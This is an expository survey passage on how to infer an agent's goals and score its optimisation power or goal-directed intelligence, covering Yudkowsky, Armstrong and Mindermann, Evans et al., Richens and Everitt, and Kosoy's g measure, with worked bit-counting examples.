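Yudkowsky's 2008 answer allows for incompetence. A claim about what an agent wants and how powerful it is must save more bits than it takes to state (see the first section). We can count these bits in the world with eight equally likely outcomes.

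Suppose an observer starts a system from a different position each time, and it always reaches outcome 5 out of eight possible outcomes. Reporting the outcome of one run takes 3 bits. She could instead state once that outcome 5 is the system's favourite and that it always gets its favourite. Naming the favourite also takes 3 bits, but after that she doesn't have to report the results of individual runs.

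| Runs | Bits to report every outcome | Bits to name the favourite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 57 |

After one success she has gained nothing, since naming the favourite used up everything it saved. After twenty she has gained 57 bits.

She should also count the bits needed to state the system's power. If she picks its success rate from a list of eight, running from 1/8 to 8/8, that takes another 3 bits and leaves a gain of 54 bits. Suppose instead that the system reaches 5 in only fifteen of the twenty runs. She can claim a success rate of 3/4 and treat the other seven outcomes as equally likely when it fails. Each success then takes 0.42 bits to report and each failure 4.81, for a total of about 30. Adding the 6 bits for the goal and the success rate gives 36, so she still gains about 24.

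She may also have to deduct bits for the idea that the system has a goal at all. If she deducts 10 bits, she needs six successes in a row before she has a net gain. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky calls what remains after all these deductions an "epistemic profit".

But "it always ends in 5" also takes 3 bits, for naming the outcome, and saves just as much. This is true even when the starting position varies. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and we can predict this without supposing that it wants to be there. According to Yudkowsky, explaining a system by its goals works better than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb the system enough that we can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow range of final results. He adds that this depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person from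 the workings of the brain, as we predict a machine from its parts, without considering what the person wants.

Describing a system by its goals also works better than the short rule if we can vary which outcomes are possible. Suppose the observer blocks some of the eight outcomes before each run. The rule "It always ends in 5" doesn't help her predict the outcome when 5 is blocked. There are 255 ways to leave at least one outcome open, and a table of what the system does in every case would take about 485 bits. A ranking of the eight outcomes takes only 15.3 bits, and if the system always gets the highest-ranked outcome that is still open, the ranking is enough to predict all 255 cases.

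However, she could reverse the ranking and suppose that the system always gets the worst outcome available. This description is essentially as short and makes exactly the same predictions.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy that specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer tries to split the policy back into the reward function and the planner. They assume she already knows the environment and the complete policy, so she can't learn any more by watching.

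Even then, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy regardless. This limits how well anyone can be sure of helping the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, if a helper has to choose left or right for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the person may lose as much as 2 if the helper chooses left. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, which is the lowest any method can guarantee.

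People usually answer this kind of argument by saying that we should prefer simple explanations, and a planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate ways to split a policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply contains the policy.
- The reward function gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
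- The reward function gives −1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs have very short descriptions. Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward function that fit must produce the policy when combined. If the instruction to combine them takes 10 bits, every such pair takes at least 990 bits, because a shorter pair plus the instruction would describe the policy in fewer than 1,000. Each degenerate pair is the policy with a little added. If the addition takes 20 bits, the pair takes at most 1,020, so the true pair can't be more than 30 bits shorter.

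We can also reverse any pair of planner and reward function, including the true one, by negating the reward function and making the planner minimise where it used to maximise. The policy stays the same and the description is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because an accurate account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. Someone who splits a policy into wants and mistakes is therefore adding information that isn't in the policy. The claim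 about length is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the result depends on the language in which we write the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, which is true of ordinary programming languages. They find that the degenerate pairs still do well when running time is counted as well as length, though for two of the three this assumes that the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair one of them is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but we could still meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

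This is serious for anyone who wants to score ability. Consider again the coin player who guesses 0 in all ten rounds with fair coins. Here is her score in bits for five ways of splitting her policy:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Her nephew to keep the coins | Takes the best option | 5.8 |
| To win the coins | Takes the worst option | 0 |
| Nothing | Says 0 out of habit | 0 |
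| To say 0 as often as possible | Takes the best option | 15.8 |
| To avoid saying 0 | Takes the worst option | 0 |

The same ten guesses can earn a player anything from the lowest possible score to the highest, depending on her goal. Watching her play other games wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who plans backwards in one game may do so in all of them. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy replied by proposing to count only the part of a policy's complexity that the goal doesn't explain.

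*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that agrees with it about every observation, so either works equally well for prediction. Explanations of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but the choice between them matters when we want to do more than predict. For example, someone who wants to do the coin player a favour has to decide whether to give the coins to her or to her nephew.

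### Assuming something about the planner

People do judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. But real mistakes tend to follow patterns. Someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit keeps making the same mistake, and a program that assumes mistakes are random will infer that she wants to smoke.

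Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two such patterns into the planner: false beliefs, and plans the agent makes and then abandons. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). When α is 0 the agent acts at random, and as α grows it more reliably takes the best option. The agent multiplies the utility of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k controls how impatient it is.

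This kind of discounting makes an agent change its mind. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the agent today, so it takes $100 now instead. A month ahead, $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, it takes the $100. A *naive* agent doesn't predict this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and takes it into account when planning.

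The examples take place on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because the other donut store was closer and she doesn't reach the cafe. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe.

The program starts with many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, randomness and naivety, all equally likely, and works out how probable each one is given the route. If Alice knows the area, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe better than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much better that she could resist the donuts. If the program is not told to assume that Beth knows the area, it finds another possible explanation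 for her detour, that she was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

In another example, an agent goes to the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's long route to the cafe. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. A version that leaves out the abandoned plans infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as a random mistake.

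Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the cafe twice rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In another, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without any background about the agent. The program and the people agreed on the top three kinds of explanation in both cases. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, which fits the routes only if the utilities lie in a narrow range. In the last experiment, 54% of the 50 people who saw the three trips inferred that the agent preferred the cafe.

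Evans and colleagues present that 54% as agreeing with the program's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided, and the evidence is weak. The comparison also can't show that either the people or the program was right, because the agents were drawings on a map and had no real preferences to check against.

The program avoids inferring reversed goals because Evans and colleagues exclude negative values of α, which would describe an agent that tends to choose the worse option. Assuming that α isn't negative is reasonable for people buying lunch, but they made this assumption before seeing any behaviour.

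Even with this assumption, competence can be hard to separate from how much the agent cares. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. In the model, α times the difference in utility is then about 2. She may care a lot and choose carelessly, with a difference of 2 and an α of 1, or care half as much and choose twice as carefully, with a difference of 1 and an α of 2. To find α, we have to fix the scale of her utilities, and we saw earlier that this scale is arbitrary.

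### Looking inside the agent

Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A woman holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She can call his bet or fold, and she calls.

She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but in this hand both lead her to call.

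Suppose we could read the program she runs. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The two programs act identically here, but it seems clear that the first is the one with the goal of winning the money.

This works only if we know what the parts of the program refer to. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, which would normally settle the matter, but we would again have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

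### Beliefs as a third unknown

The poker player's call depends on what she believes about Bob's cards as well as on what she wants and how well she plans. So an observer may have to infer her goal, beliefs and competence from the same behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed the beliefs and competence and inferred the goal. An observer who assumes the goal and competence can infer the beliefs instead.

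Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem of this kind by Richens and Everitt. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible and has two treatments. Treatment A can cure only patients with some hidden trait, and treatment B only those without it. We tell her what share of the patients have the trait, change that share, and see which treatment she chooses. If she switches from B to A when the share reaches one quarter, she must expect the two treatments to cure equally many people at that point:

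1/4 × A's cure rate = 3/4 × B's cure rate

So we have learned, without asking her, that she believes A works three times as often as B on the patients it can help.

Richens and Everitt generalise the method by changing many parts of an environment in many ways, including hiding some of the agent's observations. They tell the agent about each change and observe its response. If it always responds in the best possible way, its choices reveal which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences its utility. If it falls slightly short of the best, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables its utility depends on, so the agent doesn't have to think through a chain of consequences.

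A thermostat shows why success under so many changes requires a model. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent has to take account of what its actions now do. Levine notes that the theorem doesn't establish how such a model is stored inside the agent, or whether it is stored there at all.

A later result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers goals with several steps. If an agent can pursue a wide enough range of these goals, an observer can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Even for agents that usually fail, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of smaller goals chained together, so chains four times as long halve the error.

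Both results hold only if the observer knows the goal. If the doctor instead believed that the two treatments work equally often, but considered it three times as important to cure someone with the trait, she would switch at the same point. Levine says that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone.

### Which rewards cannot be told apart

Even if we know that an agent is competent and has accurate beliefs, several goals may fit its behaviour. Researchers have more recently studied exactly which ones. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as not knowing whether a constant has been added to every reward or all the rewards have been doubled.

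A less obvious kind of change to the rewards is called potential shaping. Suppose we add 5 to the robot's reward every time it enters the kitchen and subtract 5 every time it leaves. If it starts and finishes outside the kitchen, these changes cancel, so it has no reason to change its route. If later rewards count for less, we can adjust the amounts to have the same effect. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that changes of this kind never affect which policies are best.

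Joar Skalse and colleagues extended this result to several kinds of evidence about rewards. They treat each kind as a function from reward functions to the data we would see. If two reward functions give the same data, we can't tell them apart from that kind of evidence. Whether this matters depends on what we want to use the reward function for. If every reward function that fits the data has the same best policies, we can use any of them to find a good policy for the same environment.

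The robot's ranking of the hall and the kitchen may matter in a new environment. If it prefers the study and all three rooms are equally likely by default, it scores 1.58 bits for going to the open study, however it ranks the other two. But if we lock the study and the robot goes to the hall, it scores 1 bit if it prefers the hall to the kitchen and 0 if it prefers the kitchen. We can't tell from its earlier behaviour which it prefers.

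An agent that sometimes takes worse options can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. If the robot goes to the study 80% of the time, the hall 15% and the kitchen 5%, we can infer that it prefers the hall to the kitchen, assuming it makes costly mistakes less often. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that randomise in this way and describes all the reward functions that fit a given policy. There may still be many, because an agent may enter a room for what is there or for where it can go next. The paper also shows that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by seeing the agent pursue it with two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments.

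Sometimes an observer can't arrange such tests and has to choose among the reward functions that fit. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suggest using a kind of average of the policies that these reward functions would produce in the new environment. Their *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that for some purposes the best choice may be a reward function that doesn't fit the data. Such compromises make sense for someone who has to act without knowing the goal. They are less useful for scoring the robot in the hall, because a compromise between liking the hall and liking the kitchen may not be a goal the robot has.

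## 2020: counting only the complexity that the goal does not explain

Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that a preference for short explanations can't separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. Vanessa Kosoy thought we could learn more from behaviour than their argument suggested. In 2020 she proposed *goal-directed intelligence*, or g, a measure for finding an agent's goal and scoring its ability in one step. It counts only the complexity of a policy that remains after subtracting the complexity of describing the agent's goal and beliefs.

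The simplest idea she considered was to call a policy goal-directed if it is the best policy for some goal and some prior (the probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it observes anything). Every policy passes this test, because we can invent a goal that rewards exactly that policy. We can also invent a prior that justifies strange behavior. For example, never leaving a chair is the best policy for a man who wants to live and is certain that touching the floor would kill him.

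Suppose we allow only goals and priors with short descriptions. Ideally, the policy would be far more complex than the goal and the prior together, so that a short statement of what the agent wants and believes would summarise a lot of behaviour. But description length alone doesn't seem to allow this, because "the best policy for this goal and this prior" is itself a description of the policy. If the goal and the prior take 250 bits to describe and the rest of the phrase takes 20, the policy takes at most 270 bits, however clever it is.

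The phrase leaves out how much computation it takes to find the best policy. Perfect chess, for example, is easy to define but extremely hard to compute. Kosoy therefore decided to count computation as well as length.

### What a policy costs

In her framework, a program runs once and produces a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates. The circuit then chooses the agent's action on every turn, using a limited memory. She compares running the program to training an AI system, and running the circuit to using the system afterwards. The cost of a policy, C, combines five quantities:

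- the length of the program
- the time the program takes to run
- the memory the program needs
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the computing time on each turn
- the depth of the circuit or the number of bits it remembers between turns, whichever is larger

C is a weighted sum of these quantities. Length normally has a weight of 1, and some of the other weights may be zero. The sum uses the logarithms of the two times, so doubling the running time adds a fixed amount to C. Suppose the answer to a puzzle is a string of 30 bits. A program can store the answer, which takes 30 bits, or try all 2^30 strings, which takes about a billion steps. The base-2 logarithm of 2^30 is 30, so if time has a weight of 1, the two methods add about the same amount to C.

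### The definition

A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well meets this condition:

C(π′) ≥ cost of ζ + C(U) + g

"At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility under U and the beliefs in ζ. We calculate C(U) in the same way as the complexity of a policy, from a program that produces a circuit that computes rewards. The complexity of ζ is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a default prior, in which simple environments are more probable than complex ones.

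Suppose a machine turns scrap metal into paperclips. The simplest policy that makes at least as many paperclips as the machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the utility function has 100 and the prior has 150. Then g is 1,000 − 100 − 150 = 750. If the machine's own program has a complexity of 5,000 bits, the extra 4,000 do not raise g, because a simpler program would have done as well.

The definition requires only that some goal and prior give a score of g, so we can try every explanation of the policy and keep the best. Here are five for a machine whose own policy costs 1,000 bits:

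| What the machine wants | Cheapest policy that does as well | Goal | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 750 |
| At least one paperclip | 300 | 95 | 150 | 55 |
| To do exactly what it does | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0 | −10 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| As few paperclips as possible | 5 | 105 | 150 | −250 |

The last row is the reversed goal that caused the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which allowed a planner that looks for the worst option. Kosoy's definition considers only agents that try to do well by their goals, and this machine is so bad at having few paperclips that almost any policy does at least as well. She has added an assumption about the planner, much as Evans and colleagues did when they ruled out agents that tend to choose the worse option, so she hasn't refuted the theorem. A machine that wanted few paperclips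 but always picked the worst way to get them would score 750 for wanting many.

Her measure also gives a different result for the coin player who guesses 0 ten times. Those guesses earned between 0 and 15.8 bits of optimisation power, depending on which goal we assumed. Under her measure, no goal can give the player more than a few bits, because "always guess 0" is a very simple policy and a policy's score can't exceed its complexity. A thermostat scores close to 0 for the same reason. Levine asks what increases as we go from a thermostat to a chess engine to a person, and g is one candidate.

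### The contrived reward

A commenter challenged Kosoy on the third row of the table. For any policy, we can write a reward function that pays the agent only while it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. This function needs only a copy of the policy and a short wrapper, so every policy seems to be pursuing a goal that is at most slightly more complex than the policy itself.

Kosoy replied that by her accounting the overhead is enormous. A goal counts as explaining a policy only when it is much simpler than the policy, so an acceptable overhead would be a large negative number. The contrived goal is about as complex as the policy, so g is about 0.

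The commenter wasn't satisfied, and asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its goal if any way of compressing the reward function could be used, through the wrapper, to compress the policy by the same amount. Kosoy agreed that a policy could never be much more complex than the contrived reward, but said that it could be with other rewards. For example, the rule for counting paperclips doesn't contain instructions for making them, so compressing the rule doesn't compress the policy that makes them.

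I think this solves the problem for goals. Beliefs are harder, because someone can also hide a policy in the prior. Kosoy intended the penalty on the prior to prevent this, but her formula as written doesn't seem to do so. It penalizes an agent for neglecting environments to which the default prior gives substantial weight, but penalizes it very little for adding a strange one.

Suppose a machine presses two buttons in a patternless sequence of 1,000 presses. We could say that it wants reward and is almost certain that its environment rewards exactly this sequence and gives no further reward after a wrong press. Suppose it assigns that environment a probability of 1,023/1,024 and divides the remaining 1/1,024 among all environments in the default proportions. Every environment then keeps at least 1/1,024 of its default probability, so the penalty for the prior is at most 10 bits. If the machine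 is patient, pressing this sequence is the best it can do, and no simple policy does as well. If the goal takes another 20 bits, this pointless policy scores about 970.

Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would close this gap, because the agent's penalty for the strange environment would then be about 1,000 bits. Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), instead closes it by penalizing the description length of the prior.

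### Without limits on computing

Kosoy soon found that she didn't need to penalise computation after all. She had argued that "the best policy for this goal and this prior" is always a short description. But it counts as a description in the technical sense only if a program can use it to produce the policy. If the prior covers every computable environment and favours the simple ones, as AIXI's does, no program can compute the best policy. Programs can only approximate it, and closer approximations may require arbitrarily long programs.

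The unbounded version of g therefore uses description length in place of C, and takes AIXI's kind of prior as the default. A policy that no program can match has infinite g, and Kosoy calls it *perfectly goal-directed*. Any policy that a program can produce has a finite g, at most its description length plus a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

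Changing the universal machine affects g much less than it affects Legg and Hutter's Υ. Suppose two machines can each imitate the other with a 20-bit program, which was enough to change weights in Υ about a millionfold. In the 2023 version of g, we subtract the description length of the goal and prior from that of a policy. Each length changes by at most 20 bits, so g changes by at most 40. That hardly matters for an agent with a g of a million, but it could reverse the order of two agents that score 20 and 50.

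The measure also gives a sensible result for the odd machines on which AIXI repeats one action forever because it expects a bad outcome if it does anything else. This AIXI has the highest possible intelligence according to the Υ defined on the same machine. But if it repeats the action whatever it observes, its g is about 0, because a very short program does the same.

If we fix the goal and the prior, g is closely related to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. We treat whole policies as the outcomes and give a policy with a complexity of C bits a default probability proportional to 2^(−C). The simplest policy that does as well as the paperclip machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits, so the default chance of doing that well is roughly 2^(−1,000), which is 1,000 bits of optimisation power. Kosoy then subtracts the 250 bits needed to state the goal and the beliefs. She recommended this correction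 to Hubinger for comparing models with different goals.

### Short policies and expensive ones

Also in 2020, another writer on the same forum proposed a simpler sign of goal-directedness, a policy description that is short relative to the size of the environment. A table that lists an action for every square of a maze normally gets longer as the maze grows. But we can also describe a policy for leaving mazes as the result of learning from a reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else. The procedure for recognising the exit is equally short for a hundred squares and for a million. If the rewards varied from square to square without any pattern, their description would be as long as the table.

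Rohin Shah objected that "always choose action A" is shorter still, but he wouldn't call it goal-directed. The reply was that such an agent does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A when something goes wrong, and that its supposed goal concerns only its own output. One could therefore require goals to be about the wider world. Kosoy's measure doesn't need that rule here, because "always choose A" is too simple to score highly.

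Another commenter asked how long a chess program's description is if 50,000 bytes of code train a billion-byte network, using a 100-byte test for checkmate. The description length is at most 50,000 bytes, or 400,000 bits, even if the training takes a year. Kosoy's bounded version also counts the year of computation, but how much difference this makes depends on how heavily it weights computing time.

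Suppose a program's complexity depends only on its length and running time. Training takes 10^20 steps, or about 66 doublings. A 2,000-bit program that plays perfectly by exhaustive search takes roughly 10^120 steps, or about 399 doublings.

| Price of each doubling | Trained player | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 400,066 bits | 2,399 bits |
| 2,000 bits | About 533,000 bits | About 799,000 bits |

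At a price of 1, exhaustive search is much cheaper, and nothing plays better. So no chess player can score more than 2,399 bits for wanting to win at chess. At a price of 2,000, that ceiling rises to about 799,000 bits, and the trained player could score far more. The definition leaves the prices open. Kosoy believes that raising them can lower an agent's g by no more than a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent at low prices remains so at high ones. For agents that no finite circuit can match at a high enough price, she also suggests a different measure, which is the lowest price at which this is true.

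### Kosoy's conjectures

Kosoy listed several problems she hadn't solved, including a conjecture that chance rarely produces intelligence. If we draw policies at random, their average g should be no more than roughly the complexity of the method we use to draw them. This isn't obvious, because a long list of coin tosses is nearly always complex, but she expects hardly any of that complexity to serve a goal.

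She also asked how finely g can distinguish agents. It should be possible to find a rising series of values with some policy's g between each value and the next, but she didn't know how close together the values could be. Two further questions were how much computing it takes to evaluate g and to produce a policy with a given g.

Her most important conjecture for unknown goals was that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. If a policy has a high enough g under two different explanations, then any policy that is perfect according to one explanation should be almost perfect according to the other. If this were true, an observer who had found one good explanation of a very able agent could serve the agent well, even if other good explanations existed.

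A commenter pointed out that this still wouldn't identify the utility function, since two utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that she didn't need to identify it, only to produce behaviour that served the unknown goal. If the observed agent is already perfect, copying it is enough. She hoped for a stronger result, in which the observed agent does as well as its computing power allows, and an observer with more computing power learns to serve the same goal better.

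In the same exchange, she said she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might hold. The formal statement could fail, for example, for an agent that cares equally about proving theorems and wearing a hat, when the two don't interfere. The agent proves theorems brilliantly and always wears a hat.

| What the agent wants | Cheapest policy that does as well | Goal | Prior | Score |
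|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems and a hat | 1,010 | 110 | 150 | 750 |
| Theorems | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 750 |

Adding the hat makes the goal 10 bits more complex and explains 10 more bits of behaviour, so the score stays the same. But a helper who accepted the explanation without the hat might prove theorems without wearing one, and lose half of what the agent cares about. The measure finds the parts of a goal that are hard to achieve but can miss the easy ones.

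### Later versions

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the measure the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It covers every computable utility function and every prior supplied by a universal machine. An explanation scores higher if the policy does well under it, and lower if its description is long. She called the definition tentative and gave some similar-looking alternatives, but did not know whether they agree.

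*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes a version for observers who already know the agent's prior. The natural candidates for the agent's goal are then the utility functions that give the highest or nearly the highest score. Kosoy expects the answer to become more stable as g increases, but she doesn't expect a stable answer for every object, since there is no standard way to give a rock a utility function.

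Kosoy tried to make this precise for AIXI-like agents with infinite g. Small, occasional changes to the reward might not affect such an agent's choices, so she conjectured only that its long-run rewards would be essentially unique. A note in the text now marks that conjecture as false too, though other versions might still be true. Even a true version would cover only perfect agents, and Kosoy points out that nobody can improve on what those agents already do. For imperfect agents, an error in inferring the goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skillfully.

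All these versions assume that we know where the agent ends and the world begins. A person's outputs might be muscle movements or signals leaving the brain, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a private train of thought should count too. Kosoy and Appel approach this problem in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by treating agents as programs that the universe runs. Their theory is called infra-Bayesian because it lets an agent hold a range of probabilities where it can't settle on one. They use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to work out, from a hypothesis about the universe, which computations the universe is running.

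To score one of these programs for a given goal, we imagine replacing its policy with one drawn at random, with simple policies more likely. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the random policy would serve the goal at least as well as the program's own. This is optimisation power again, but with the agent located inside the world. Kosoy wants to use the score to find agents within a hypothesis about the universe, so that an AI could pick out its user and infer what the user wants.

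The physicalist score depends on the program's source code as well as its behaviour. Kosoy thinks this may be a minor difference, because the code mainly serves to locate the agent. A larger difference arises for agents that can run other programs on a computer, since their policy includes which programs they run. This might distinguish the two poker players who call for opposite reasons, if one runs a program to work out the odds from the cards and the other runs one to study Bob's confidence.

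### Agents with different goals

Goal-directed intelligence avoids some problems of earlier scores. It measures every agent in bits, and multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which policies do at least as well as the agent's. An agent gets no credit for having a complicated goal. It shouldn't get credit for built-in facts either, as long as the score properly accounts for the complexity of the prior. If a machine opens a safe because its maker stored the 1,000-bit combination in it, the machine needs a prior containing that combination, and the extra bits needed to describe that prior roughly cancel the bits the machine gains from it.

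But an agent with an easy goal still can't score highly. Two players can fill a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, so searching all of them takes about 19 doublings. If each doubling counts for 1 bit, someone who cares only about winning at tic-tac-toe can score little more than 19 bits plus the length of a simple search program. She might have been a great mathematician if she had wanted to be, but g depends only on what her policy achieves for the goal she has.

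The score is also relative to the agent's own beliefs. A navigator with a detailed but wrong chart may plan very well, run aground every time, and still have a high g. This is reasonable if we want to separate planning from luck or misinformation, but it means a higher g doesn't show which of two agents will get more of what it wants.

Another problem, which Kosoy lists, is that the utility functions in these definitions depend only on the agent's actions and observations, while people also care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. Suppose a woman sends bed nets abroad and never learns what happened. She may want less malaria and believe that nets prevent it, or want more malaria and believe that nets cause it. Her behaviour is the same either way, and so is the utility of everything she sees herself do. Kosoy excluded the reversed goal from the planner,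 but a reversed belief about nets makes it possible again.

### Calculating it

No program can calculate the unbounded version, for the same reason that none can calculate Υ. Nobody could even prove that a particular program has a very high g. A program with a high g has no short description. If somebody could prove that some policy needs at least a million bits, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, then run the policy named in it. That short program would describe the policy in far fewer than a million bits, contradicting the proof.

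The bounded version involves finite circuits, but an observer would still have to find a goal and a prior, then rule out every simpler policy that does as well by them. She would also need the agent's whole policy, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises the question of how we could know what a person would have done in situations that never arose. She can, however, lower the score for a particular explanation. If someone writes a 600-bit program that makes as many paperclips as the machine does, the machine's score for the goal of making paperclips falls from 750 to at most 350, even though the machine hasn't changed.

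## 2018 to 2026: measurements in grid worlds and language models

To get numbers, researchers had to use narrower measures than Kosoy's. They chose a small world or a fixed set of questions, limited the possible goals, and calculated how well those goals explained a system's behavior. Their scores measure quite different things, and a system can do well on several of them without much ability.

### Agent or device?

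In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) asked when it makes sense to explain a system by a goal. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its physical workings and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws tell us why a falling stone follows a parabola, which we couldn't learn from saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. A neural network that plays Go is simpler to explain by a goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while its physical description is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting".

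Their method makes two sets of predictions about the same behaviour. One comes from a mixture of *devices*, which are rules that give the next action directly from what the system has just seen and done. The other comes from a mixture of *agents*, each of which has a goal and takes the best action for it with some fixed probability. The observer starts by giving each mixture a probability of one half. After watching the system, she applies Bayes' rule:

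Probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the actions she saw under the agent mixture, and D is their probability under the device mixture.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so a device could follow any of about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

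Suppose the system is moving right and takes ten more steps to the right through empty cells. Each is the only best step toward the magenta balloon and a wrong step for the other three. The device mixture updates after each step, giving the first a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on, which comes to 1/286 for all ten. For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or 1/11 for all ten. Magenta is one of four equally likely goals, so dividing by 4 gives 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 286/(286 + 44), or 0.87. The rule "keep going right" also fits these steps, but the device mixture gives them a lower probability because it has to divide its probability among so many other rules.

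Orseau and colleagues moved the system by hand along several paths. The table converts their results into the number of bits needed to report each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
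| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The fifth path looks like an agent's only if the agent can switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation takes 132.9 bits, which is worse than the device explanation. The version in the table allows switching, with a probability that shrinks over time.

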